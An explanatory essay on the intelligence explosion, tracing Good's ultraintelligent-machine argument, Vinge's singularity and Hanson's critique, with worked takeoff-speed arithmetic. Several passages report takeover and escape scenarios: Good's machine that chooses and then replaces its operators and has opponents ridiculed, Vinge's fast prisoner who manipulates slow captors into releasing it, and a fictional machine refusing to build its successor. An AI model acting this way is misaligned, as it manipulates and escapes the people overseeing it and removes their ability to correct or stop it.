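# Superintelligence, the intelligence explosion, and Vernor Vinge's remark "Yes, but only briefly"

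## Superintelligence, human-level AI and self-improvement in plain terms

The best-known answer to the question "Will computers ever be as smart as humans?" is "Yes, but only briefly", which is attributed to Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction writer. It is a prediction that artificial intelligence (AI) will reach the human level and surpass it very soon afterwards.

The next stage would be superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds humans in all or virtually all cognitive tasks. A common account of how AI would get there is the intelligence explosion, in which AI helps to build better AI, faster and faster. The statistician I. J. Good coined that phrase in 1965, when no computer could play chess well. By 2026, the leading AI companies were openly discussing how much of the design of their next systems they could hand to their current ones.

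### The basic terms

In this literature, intelligence means performance. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter reviewed more than seventy definitions before settling on their own. Their definition, quoted in *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), is that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that observes and acts, whether a person, a crow or a program. Legg and Hutter wrote in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that performing well across many environments is "all that matters", so the definition leaves out what goes on inside the agent.

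So the argument doesn't depend on whether machines are conscious. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016, and the score would be the same whether or not AlphaGo was conscious. Someone who is certain that machines can never be conscious can still expect them to design better drugs than any chemist.

In practice, researchers measure AI with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks scored by the share a system solves. Combining the results is difficult because, as Toby Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, there is no agreed way to weigh one ability against another. He adds that some researchers would rather measure something else entirely. François Chollet, for example, defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills. On his view, a program that needs a million practice games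 to play as well as a child does after a hundred is less intelligent than the child.

Human-level AI, also commonly called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that does about as well as people across the range of cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, sets the bar at the median person on most cognitive tasks. Unlike a chess computer, a system would qualify if it could take over an ordinary office job and handle the letters, the budget, the difficult client and next year's new software about as well as the previous employee did.

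Such a system would not match people equally at every task, though. AI models already beat humans at many tasks and fall short at others, so Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman in many ways from the start. It would become "as smart as humans" only when its weakest abilities reached human level, and by then its strongest would be far past that level, which alone would shorten any period of equality.

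Definitions of superintelligence differ on which humans it has to beat, and on whether "all tasks" means every task. Genewein and colleagues give a very demanding definition. Their superintelligence would reliably outdo tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology, and it would work at least ten times as fast, finishing within a year. They exclude AlphaGo and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because each is superhuman in only one domain. They add that a superintelligence would not be all-knowing or all-powerful.

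Recursive self-improvement is AI improving the design of AI, with each improved version doing the next round of work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that this does not require a program to edit its own code. The loop can run through AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and computing hardware at once, provided that the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next.

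Matrix multiplication is a small example of how AI could help improve AI. Neural networks, the programs behind modern AI, spend much of their computing time multiplying large tables of numbers, and in 2022 researchers used AI to find a more efficient way to do it. If a discovery like that makes the next model cheaper to train, and that model then finds a better method, the self-improvement loop has completed one cycle. AI has only assisted research if the company just keeps the money it saves.

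An intelligence explosion is a rapid, accelerating rise in AI ability driven by recursive self-improvement. The *Superintelligence FAQ*, an explainer from 2016, imagines an AI that at first makes forty breakthroughs in AI research a year, about one every nine days, each of which makes it roughly 10% faster. If it starts on 1 January, the first breakthrough comes around the 10th and the next around the 18th. By 20 March it is making one a day, and before the end of the month, one every second. The arithmetic is more or less right, but the result depends on the assumption that the hundredth breakthrough is no harder to find than the first. Much of the later dispute is about that assumption.

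It helps to distinguish speed from intelligence, as Hutter (2012) does in *Can Intelligence Explode?*. If an AI with Einstein's abilities makes one great discovery every five years, moving it to a computer two hundred times as fast would let it make one about every nine days. It would have the same thoughts, only sooner, but outside observers might struggle to tell its greater speed from greater intelligence.

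Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. The *Superintelligence FAQ* illustrates a slow takeoff with an invented intelligence scale on which the least able adults score 60, the average person 100 and Einstein 200. Computers gain two points a year, reaching the level of the least able adults in 2050, the average person in 2070 and Einstein in 2120. In the FAQ's moderate takeoff, AI goes from below a smart adult to far above Einstein in about a year. In its fast takeoff, the whole rise takes days or weeks.

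### Three claims that people run together

Vinge's answer implies that machines can surpass us and will do so soon after matching us. Popular accounts usually add a third claim, that self-improvement will be the cause. It is a mistake to accept or reject all three claims together, as many people do, because superintelligence could be possible without coming quickly, and could come quickly without self-improvement.

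The argument that superintelligence is possible rests mostly on what software can do and brains cannot. Genewein and colleagues note that engineers can copy a program along with everything it has learned, run it on faster chips, give it a far larger working memory, and pass one copy's experience on to all the others. Anyone with one human-level system and enough hardware can run a million copies of it. In the same report, Genewein and colleagues consider it unlikely that AI would stall at or near the human level, at least once many copies work together.

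None of this establishes when superintelligence will arrive. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a mathematical model with one threshold for AGI and a higher one for superintelligence. The time AI takes to get from the first to the second depends on how strongly it feeds back into AI research. It takes 72 years in the slow case and less than half a year in the rapid one. The thresholds are illustrative and the figures are not forecasts. Superintelligence arrives in both cases, but Vinge's "only briefly" fits only the rapid one.

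AI could pass through the human range quickly without improving itself. One reason is that the range, from an ordinary person to the best, may be narrow. Evolution took about fifty million years to get from the first rat-like animals to chimpanzees and only about five million to get from chimpanzees to people, and the gap between an average person and Einstein took no evolution. So the *Superintelligence FAQ* redraws its scale, with the least able adults at 90, the average person at 98 and Einstein at 100. If computers still gain two points a year, they now match the least able in 2050, the average person in 2054 and Einstein in 2055, and by 2060 they are as far above Einstein as he is above the least able. Crossing the human range takes five years instead of seventy, with the same steady progress. The redrawn scale may not be right, because evolutionary time is a loose guide to how hard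 engineers will find the same steps.

Growing inputs are another route. AISafety.info, a site that explains AI risk to newcomers, describes a case in which effective computing power grows tenfold a year and, within a decade, goes from the equivalent of one human to the equivalent of all humans. Genewein and colleagues reach the tenfold figure by multiplying yearly gains of about 1.5 times from better chips, 2.5 times from higher spending and 3 times from more efficient algorithms, then rounding down. Human engineers and investors could in principle supply all of these gains. The weak point in the argument is the link between computing power and ability. If each further step in ability takes ten times as much computing as the last, tenfold yearly growth produces only steady progress.

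The DeepMind report therefore treats recursive improvement as one of four pathways from AGI to superintelligence. The other three are larger models and more data, a new kind of algorithm, and large groups of AI agents that together can do what no single agent can. The four can happen at the same time, which would make it hard to tell afterwards which of them had led to superintelligence.

Self-improvement can also stop after limited gains. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself and training on the results, so each version produced better training data for the next. It became superhuman at all three games, and then its progress levelled off. Ord defines recursive self-improvement broadly enough to include cases where the gains soon fizzle out. Under that definition, evidence that AI speeds up AI research shows that a loop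 exists, but not how far it will run. Similarly, a chess engine that overtakes the world champion and is out of reach a few years later is evidence that AI passed through human level quickly in chess, but not evidence about self-improvement.

### Three shapes of growth

How quickly AI moves from one level of ability to another depends on the shape of its progress, and three shapes recur throughout the debate. As an example, an ability might start at 1 and reach 2 after two years.

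Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. At half a point a year, a quantity that starts at 1 goes to 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3, and each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every period. If an ability starts at 1 and doubles every two years, it grows to 2, 4, 8 and then 16.

In faster-than-exponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Ord takes his example from Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, who described it in 1985. Suppose AI does all the research needed to make computers faster. Once computers have doubled in speed, the AI running on them does research twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half the time. If the first doubling takes two years, the next three take one year, six months and three months.

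| Ability reached | Linear | Exponential | Faster than exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | year 2 | year 2 | year 2 |
| 4 | year 6 | year 4 | year 3 |
| 8 | year 14 | year 6 | year 3½ |
| 16 | year 30 | year 8 | year 3¾ |

At year 2, nobody could use those figures to tell the three apart. Finer measurements would help, but Ord argues that in general no stretch of past data can settle whether a process will go on to explode.

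Solomonoff's doublings all fit inside four years, so on paper the speed becomes infinite at the end of the fourth year. Ord calls this singular growth. Growth can be faster than exponential without being singular. If an ability rises by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after, it goes from 100 to 110 to 132 to about 172. If the pattern continues, the ability rises ever more steeply but stays finite at every date.

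Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach infinity. Growth meets a limit first, perhaps in the hardware, the training data or the time an experiment needs, and the curve flattens into an S shape. For Vinge's remark, where the curve flattens matters more than whether it does. A curve that flattens at a thousand times the human level still passes through the human level at full speed, but one that flattens just above it would leave people and machines nearly equal for a long time.

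The shape of the progress curve also depends on the unit of measurement. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating for players. Measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent, the same programs have improved exponentially, because Elo is a logarithm of those odds. People who disagree about whether progress is explosive may therefore be disagreeing about units. Vinge's "briefly" is a claim about years, so it doesn't depend on how ability is measured. The number of years between the first chess program to match an average player and the first to beat the champion is the same on any scale.

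### Why speed matters for catastrophic risk

Takeoff speed determines how much time people have to test, correct or stop a system before a stronger one replaces it. If a thorough safety evaluation takes three months and a new model comes out once a year, evaluators finish nine months before the next release. If a new model comes out every month, the system they evaluated is three generations old by the time they finish. Ord expects self-improvement to speed up AI's abilities more than it speeds up safety research, deliberation inside companies or public understanding. Larger jumps between models would also take away the chance to learn from systems strong enough to do harm but too weak to do irreparable harm. A developer a few months ahead of its rivals could gain an unbeatable lead. A slow takeoff wouldn't guarantee that people avoid these problems, because they could waste the extra time.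 Ord lists measures that would control the pace directly, including limits on how much capability may rise in a month and enforced pauses when AI reaches set levels of ability.

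## Good's ultraintelligent machine and the first argument for an explosion, 1951 to 1982

The expectation that machines would quickly overtake people is older than the name "artificial intelligence". In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing, who had worked out the basic principles of computing in the 1930s, gave a talk on a BBC radio discussion programme. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) said that once machines had begun to think they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. He was thinking of machines that learn, and did not describe one machine designing the next. In another warning that year, quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019), Turing supposed that people might keep the machines in their place by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but thought we would still feel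 greatly humbled.

John von Neumann, another founder of computing, came close to the idea of an explosion in lectures he gave in 1949. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early writing on the dangers of AI, quotes the passage. Von Neumann said that a machine below a "critical size" can build only machines simpler than itself, but above that size each machine can build more complex ones, and the process can become "explosive". He was describing growth in complexity, though, and each generation in such a process could take a century.

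People also credit von Neumann with the word "singularity", based on *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary by his friend, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the acceleration of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as we know them. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, as 1/x does at zero. Ulam doesn't record which of them used the word, and the passage doesn't mention thinking machines. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, remarked that von Neumann still seemed to have normal progress in mind.

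### Good's first version

I. J. Good, who had broken German codes alongside Turing in the Second World War, supplied the missing mechanism, which was machines designing better machines. He first described it in December 1958, in a lecture sponsored by an IBM laboratory that was mostly about perceptrons, an early kind of artificial neural network. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) supposed that once someone had designed a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, people could use it to design a better one. At that point an "explosion" would "clearly occur". Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and nobody would need to work. The result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, so the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people.

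In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat dates Good's work on perceptrons for IBM to 1960 and the idea of the intelligence explosion to 1962. The printed lecture shows that Good had the idea by the end of 1958.

Good also made a point in the lecture much like Vinge's "only briefly". He thought that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near the critical size. If so, the world would go from having no very good machines to having plenty of superb ones, with "only a very short transition period" in between. He wanted more work on simulating intelligence on ordinary computers because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. Useful narrow programs such as AlphaFold arrived before any machine that outdoes people at everything. That counts against Good's reason for expecting a short transition, unless narrow programs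 don't qualify as mechanical brains.

### The argument of 1965

The famous version came seven years after the lecture. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The argument that follows takes him one sentence. Written out as steps, it runs:

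1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.
5. So machines would leave human intelligence far behind.

The first step is true by definition, but the definition is strict. A machine that outdid every chemist, lawyer and poet would not qualify if it designed computers only as well as an average engineer. The argument therefore starts well above the human level and does not address how long AI would take to get from matching people to far surpassing them. Good's answer to that question was a guess about cost. The computing pioneer B. V. Bowden had said on television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to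 make human brains "by the usual method". Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build it could get ultraintelligence for double the cost. He gave no calculation for the figure. If it is right, AI would stay at the human level for about as long as it takes to double a budget, but if the true multiple is a thousand, it could stay there for decades.

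The second step is mostly right. Design is thinking, but getting a design to work also takes parts, money and trials. Good expected the builders of the first machine to find the right settings for its network by "speculation, theory, and experiment". A cleverer designer may need fewer six-month experiments, but each one still takes six months.

The third step depends on what the new machines are supposed to be better than. If the first ultraintelligent machine is a better designer than the people who built it were together, it can improve on their work and build something better than itself. But Good's definition compares the machine with any one person, and its builders were probably a large team with decades of earlier work behind them. A machine that is a better engineer than any individual might still be a worse one than five thousand engineers together, though running thousands of copies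 would close much of that gap. There might also be little left to improve, just as a genius can't play noughts and crosses better than a careful adult, who already plays it perfectly. The first ultraintelligent machine seems unlikely to be anywhere near perfect, but that is a judgement about engineering and doesn't follow from the definition.

A machine that could design a better one might not do so. Good mentions a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses because it doesn't want to lose its job. He replies that such a machine could still improve itself gradually, by acquiring new equipment, until nobody would recognise it.

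### From a better machine to an explosion

The serious gap lies between steps 3 and 4. Suppose that the first ultraintelligent machine scores 100 on some scale of ability, and that each machine designs a better successor, for ever. Good's third step then holds at every generation. These are three of the histories that could follow:

| Successor | Gains shrink | Gains take longer | Gains grow and come faster |
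|---|---|---|---|
| First | 110 in year 1 | 110 in year 1 | 110 in year 1 |
| Second | 115 in year 2 | 120 in year 3 | 130 in year 1½ |
| Third | 117.5 in year 3 | 130 in year 7 | 170 in year 1¾ |
| Fourth | 118.75 in year 4 | 140 in year 15 | 250 in year 1⅞ |

When each gain is half the size of the last, ability never reaches 120. When the gains stay the same size but each takes twice as long as the last, ability has no ceiling, though the tenth successor arrives only after about a thousand years. Only the last column shows an explosion. To get that result, Good needed the further premise that better machines find improvements faster than improvements become harder to find. He didn't state such a premise, and without it "unquestionably" is far too strong.

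Good expected electronic parts to run perhaps a million times as fast as neurons, which could have given him a reply. Suppose that each improvement takes twice as much thought as the last. A machine that thought a million times as fast as its makers would get through about twenty improvements before one took it as long as the first would have taken them. That would be an enormous burst of progress, even though it would eventually slow down. The reply works only if nearly all the time goes into thinking, and if faster parts speed up thought by the same factor. Good doubted the second condition because the brain does far more work in parallel than any computer of his day did.

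Step 5 doesn't depend on an explosion. The first ultraintelligent machine by definition far surpasses everyone, so people are already far behind in all three columns of the table. An explosion would change how much further behind they fall, and how quickly. Later writers kept Good's outline and worked on the gap in it. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, credits Good with the basic argument, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky treats the returns on reinvested intelligence as an open problem.

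### How Good thought people would build it

Most of the 1965 paper is about brains. Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain a vast artificial neural network. To explain how it might store memories and meanings, he adapted the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory that a thought corresponds to a group of neurons firing together. Good estimated that the cerebral cortex has about five billion neurons, all able to work at once, so he expected the machine to be "ultraparallel", with millions of units running at the same time. He suggested connecting them by tiny radio transmitters and receivers. Two artificial neurons would count as connected if they were tuned to nearly the same frequency, and closer tuning would strengthen the connection.

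The machine would learn by positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does, and Good thought it could pick up the meanings of words that way without anyone first solving the problems of semantics. It would need to use ordinary language very well, so that its instructor could teach it quickly and it could later teach the instructor. It could also use an ordinary computer and a large information-retrieval system. Apart from the radios in Good's design, this roughly describes a modern AI system, which is a very large neural network trained on language, partly by reinforcement, and often connected to search tools. Good declined to guess how the later machines would work, because ultraintelligent machines would design them.

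Good also tried to estimate what an ultraintelligent machine would be worth. An economist had valued John Maynard Keynes's worth to the world at £100,000 million or more. Good suggested a million times that for the machine, a "megakeynes", but admitted that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the machine might do harm on the same scale. Simulating every neuron of a brain at ten dollars each would cost about a hundred billion dollars. He doubted that anyone would invest more than a thousandth of a keynes, or £100 million, before seeing the machine work.

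### The forecast that failed

In 1958 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which puts it between about 1972 and 1988. The guess applied only if one was built within a hundred years, which he thought more likely than not. By 1965 he was predicting a more powerful machine, though he was more cautious about the date. He thought it more probable than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century and that it would lead to an intelligence explosion. Good (1970), in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, still expected such a machine within a few decades.

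The twentieth century ended without an ultraintelligent machine. Good's argument is about what would happen once such a machine existed, so it remains untested. The miss is also only weak evidence against his forecast of "more probable than not", since well-judged forecasts made at 60% fail four times in ten.

But the missed prediction does make Good less credible on how hard the engineering is, which weakens his claims that ultraintelligence would cost only twice as much as human-level intelligence and that the transition would be very short. He was decades off on the first machine and may be as far off on the gap between the first and the second. Open Philanthropy (2016), a foundation that funds work on AI risk, found signs that such over-optimism was widespread among early AI researchers. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, was already saying that machines existed that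 could think, learn and create.

### Docility, and Minsky's warning

Good called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough" to tell people how to control it. People often leave out that condition when they quote him. As a safety plan it is nearly circular, because people who didn't know how to control the machine would need its advice, but they could rely on that advice only if the machine was already on their side.

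By 1970 Good had also seen a problem with switching off the power, the measure Turing had mentioned. In a passage that lukeprog quotes, he described a machine that recommends its own operators, advises paying them well, and picks older men who don't fear losing their jobs. Later it replaces them with robots and has its opponents ridiculed. It needs no force at the start because people take its advice. Good concluded that people must watch the machine's motivation, as they should a politician's, and he hoped the safeguards would be thoroughly discussed by 1980. In 1982 he returned to the idea of asking the machine. Philosophers had failed to settle ethics in 2,500 years, so he would not rule out building an ultraintelligent machine first and having it solve the philosophical problems, though this would mean trusting a machine whose own ethics were unsettled.

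The 1965 paper opens by saying that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat found among Good's papers, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. The note gives no sign that he had stopped believing in the explosion.

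Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, came to a similar worry through Vinge's fiction. Vinge's novella *True Names* first appeared in 1981, according to Kelly (2010) in *Singular Visionary*. Minsky's *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names* (1984) is dated 1 October 1984, and the copyright page of Vinge's *True Names* (1984) gives the same year. Minsky revised the afterword considerably for the web, so the printed wording may differ.

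Minsky expected programmers to stop spelling out each step and simply tell computers what they wanted. This was risky because the more freedom a computer has in choosing the means, the more ways it can misinterpret the request, and people are often wrong about what they want. He thought the "ultimate risk" would come when people designed goal-achieving programs that make themselves more and more powerful. People would be tempted to do this to gain power and to avoid the effort of working out their own desires. With machines that powerful, the slightest accident of careless design could lead them to put their goals ahead of ours. In Minsky's argument, a program much less able than its makers could start the process if they had built it to improve itself, whereas Good's argument begins with a machine that already far surpasses everyone. Minsky didn't say how long the program would take to overtake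 its makers.

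## Vinge's singularity and the remark "Yes, but only briefly", 1983 to 2010

Vernor Vinge, whose novella had prompted Minsky's warning, did have a view on how long machines would take to overtake people. He wrote science fiction, selling his first story in 1964, and taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University until 2000. His novels *A Fire Upon the Deep*, *A Deepness in the Sky* and *Rainbows End* each won the Hugo Award, the field's best-known prize, according to Norwescon (2009), a science-fiction convention. He died in 2024.

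Vinge was using the word "singularity" by 1982, when he sat on a panel at an AI conference at Carnegie Mellon University. He told the story in a 2008 interview that Orban published after Vinge's death, in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (2024). The roboticist Hans Moravec told Vinge that he agreed with everything except the word. Moravec thought that anyone who took part in the change would find it smooth and perfectly intelligible, and he intended to "ride that curve" himself.

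Vinge published the idea the next year in a short article for the magazine *Omni*. In its central passage, quoted in *Will AI kill us all* (2026), he wrote that people would soon create "intelligences greater than our own", and that history would then reach a turning point as hard to see into as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". The comparison is about prediction and leaves open how fast anything happens. *Will AI kill us all* also traces the warning that AI could cause human extinction to this article, but Good had mentioned that possibility in his 1958 lecture.

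The mathematical meaning of "singularity" has misled many readers. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, explained that he meant a place where the rules change profoundly and the future becomes harder to predict. His singularity doesn't require anything to become infinite, unlike the singular growth that Ord describes.

In Vinge's 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime*, the singularity comes shortly after 2210 because a plague war delayed progress. Broderick (2001), in *Excerpts from The Spike*, quotes Vinge's apology for the late date: he "needed civilization to last long enough to hang a plot on it". In the afterword, Vinge told readers that they would live through the real singularity unless there was a general war.

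### The essay of 1993

Vinge made his fullest argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which he wrote for a symposium that NASA sponsored in March 1993. He began with four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise:

- Engineers build a computer that is superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, becomes a superhuman intelligence.
- People work so closely with computers that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
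- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Having several routes made Vinge more confident, since failure on one wouldn't block the rest. But he noted that all except the biological one depend largely on better hardware. If chips had stopped improving in 1995, all three would have stalled.

Vinge thought that improving people with machines, which he called intelligence amplification, was very likely easier than building AI alone, because the hardest problems are already solved in humans. In 1993 he wrote that someone with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get the top score on any written intelligence test. This makes it hard to tell when amplification has produced something superhuman, because by the standard of written tests it already had, and Vinge clearly meant something much greater.

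He expected the event within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had complained that AI enthusiasts had been promising this for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. As of December 2026, that forecast is still open.

The dates came mostly from trends in computer hardware. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants had agreed with Moravec that computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032, which is almost exactly Vinge's range. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than people assume, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, the smaller gap closes in about fifteen years and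 the larger in about fifty. Vinge thought that with the larger gap there might never be a singularity, because engineers would fail to automate the design of ever more complex chips and hardware would stop improving.

Vinge's argument for speed starts from a comparison with evolution. Animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection, which tests each change on living creatures. A species takes many generations to acquire thicker fur, as its thin-furred members freeze, whereas a person can picture the coming winter and sew a coat. Vinge wrote that because people can run such "what ifs" in their heads, they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Machines that ran such simulations much faster still would leave us as far behind as we have left the animals. They would also create even more intelligent machines, in less time with each generation.

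The comparison is good evidence that a new way of solving problems can be enormously faster than an old one, but much weaker evidence that the next step will bring a similar gain. People changed the method when they replaced trials on living bodies with trials in the imagination, while a faster computer may only run the same method more quickly. Vinge wrote that he could offer only analogies for what might happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the event.

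He also distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. Weak superhumanity is a mind like ours running much faster. Vinge imagines a prisoner locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. One week for the captors would be about 19,000 years for the prisoner, who would surely come up with some "helpful advice" that led to release. He used the example to argue against the engineer Eric Drexler, who hoped that people could confine such machines and use their answers safely. Strong superhumanity would be a better kind of mind. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed through a thousand years of dog life, would ever reach a human insight.

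### Where the remark comes from

"Yes, but only briefly" is attributed to Vinge, but there is no known first-hand record of him saying it. The line doesn't appear in his interviews with *Wired* (1995), IT World Canada (*AI will surpass human intelligence after 2020*, 2007) or Orban (2008). He may have said it in a talk or in conversation, or an admirer may have summarized his view in one line.

Vinge did hold the view expressed in the remark. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he observed that most of the controversy was about whether people can create human equivalence in a machine. If they can, he wrote, "there is little doubt that beings more intelligent can be constructed shortly thereafter". The remark has the same structure, answering yes to whether machines can match human intelligence and then adding that the match will be brief.

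Two years later he told Kelly, in an interview for *Wired*, that if we ever make machines as smart as humans, it is "only a small leap" to imagine us soon afterwards making machines smarter than any human, or causing them to be made. Elon University's database of early predictions about the internet dates the interview to 1995 and records the passage as a direct quotation.

The closest match to the remark is in Broderick's report of a talk Vinge gave to computing professionals in San Diego in February 1995. Vinge was answering the mathematician Roger Penrose, who held that real intelligence depends on undiscovered physics inside neurons. If so, Vinge replied, engineers could learn to use that physics too, though it might take extra decades. His main point was what would follow: "What do you build five months after that!" Then he asked what the machine would build, given another five months.

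Vinge conceded that human-level AI might arrive decades late, but insisted that the next step would still be quick. How long human-level AI takes to arrive is a separate question from how long AI then stays at that level. Someone can therefore accept or reject "only briefly" whether they expect a human-level machine next year or not before 2080.

### How long "briefly" is

The remark is a claim about time at human level, which is how long AI takes to cross the human range, from an ordinary person to the best. If progress is steady, the calculation is a single division:

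time at human level = width of the human range ÷ rate of progress

Suppose that the best person at some task is eight times as able as an ordinary one. The range is then three doublings wide. If AI doubles its ability every four months, it crosses the range in twelve months. If progress is twice as fast, it takes six. A few other combinations give very different answers:

| Width of the human range | Doubling every 18 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months |
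|---|---|---|---|
| 1 doubling | 18 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| 3 doublings | 4½ years | 12 months | 6 months |
| 10 doublings | 15 years | 3 years 4 months | 20 months |

A machine could spend a short time in the human range because progress is fast or because the range is narrow, so testing the remark requires both figures. At the pace in the eighteen-month column, which was roughly the pace of computer hardware when Vinge spoke, ability rises by only about 21% in his "five months". A machine that matched an ordinary person in January would be slightly better than that in June. To surpass everyone by then, it would need much faster progress or a very narrow human range.

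The width of the range also depends on whom the machine has to beat. Vinge usually spoke of surpassing any individual human. If the target is instead a team of a thousand of the best people, and a thousand people are a thousand times as able as one, the range grows by about ten doublings. At one doubling every four months, the crossing then takes more than four years. Real teams gain much less from each extra member, so the true figure would be lower, but a machine could still be far ahead of every individual for some time while remaining behind a large laboratory.

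The calculation is harder for intelligence as a whole, because AI's abilities are so uneven. If AI crosses the human range in arithmetic between 1945 and 1950 and in plumbing between 2035 and 2040, there is no year in which it is at the human level in both, and the answer to the question would be "never exactly".

### Why machines might pass people quickly

There is no obvious reason for progress in AI to stop at the human level. That level is the one evolution happened to reach with a brain that must fit through a birth canal and run on about twenty watts. A company whose program matches a typical accountant in March has the same engineers in April, and the same reasons to improve the program. But this only shows that AI will keep improving. If progress was slow before AI reached the human level, it could be just as slow afterward.

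The human level could also be special for a program that learns by imitating people, because it has plenty of examples of ordinary work, fewer of excellent work and none of superhuman work. Its progress might slow as it reaches the level of the best people, keeping it near human level for longer than its earlier pace suggested. Programs that learn by trial and error, as AlphaZero did by playing against itself, can escape that limit wherever their success can be measured without human examples.

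Another reason to expect machines to stay at human level only briefly is that owners of a human-level program can copy it and run it faster. How soon they could do so depends on whether the hardware or the software arrives last. Vinge expected the software to be tricky, with many false starts, so that self-aware machines would appear only when hardware was already substantially more powerful than the brain. There would then be spare computing power from the first day. But if the first human-level system needed an entire data centre to keep up with one person, a hundredfold speed-up would require hardware a hundred times as good, which would take about ten years at one doubling every eighteen months. Even then, speed alone would give only weak superhumanity.

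AI could also help to build its successor, the subject of the second of Vinge's two questions in San Diego. Only this reason involves an intelligence explosion. In the earlier example, three doublings took four months each, or twelve months in all. If each doubling instead halves the time to the next, the three take four, two and one months, or seven in all.

In this example, an explosion therefore shortens AI's stay in the human range by only five months, so someone who rejects the explosion has little reason to reject the remark. The explosion makes a far greater difference afterwards. At the steady pace, AI needs another year to go from eight times the ordinary person to sixty-four times, while in the accelerating case it needs less than a month. The feedback could also be too weak to keep up with the difficulty of the work. If each doubling took twice as long as the last, the stay would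 last 28 months.

### The exchange of 1998

The economist Robin Hanson thought that conversations about the singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine the idea properly, so he invited 34 people to comment on it, as *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998) describes. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered them. A two-week discussion followed in September on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology. Hanson had also invited Good and Minsky, but neither was among the thirteen.

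Vinge was used to people doubting that human-level AI was possible, but this group mostly attacked his claim that the world after the singularity would be "unknowable", and he weakened this to "qualitatively less understandable". The remaining question was timing, which Hanson (1998) treated as the central issue in *Singularity*, a post to the list. Hanson wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that our descendants might become almost unimaginable over a billion years. But Vinge was suggesting that it would take a few years, starting within a few decades, and Hanson wanted to see the argument for that.

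In a reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Vinge again argued from a comparison with evolution. Life evolved by natural selection, a kind of simulation that ran no faster than the world itself. Then humans began to run simulations in their heads and adapted several orders of magnitude faster. Now they were building devices that could run simulations faster than brains, and Vinge found it plausible that a similar speed-up would follow.

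Hanson took this to mean that progress speeds up as the processors behind it get faster, and he offered two facts against it. Progress had accelerated enormously over the previous hundred thousand years, until about a century ago, while brains ran at the same speed. Computers had become vastly faster over the past century, but the rate of progress had not increased much. Even if the principle was right, he added, Vinge would still have to say how much a given increase in processor speed accelerates progress.

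The long acceleration shows that progress can speed up without faster brains, presumably because there were more people and they had writing, trade and better tools. It doesn't show that faster brains would make no difference. The record of computers is harder for Vinge to explain, but those computers did calculations for people who still did most of the thinking. If an engineer spends nine hours thinking for every hour of calculation, an infinitely fast computer saves 10% of her time. A machine that also did the thinking would be a different case, and nobody had one in 1998. Hanson's demand for a number was the strongest part of his post, and Vinge never gave one.

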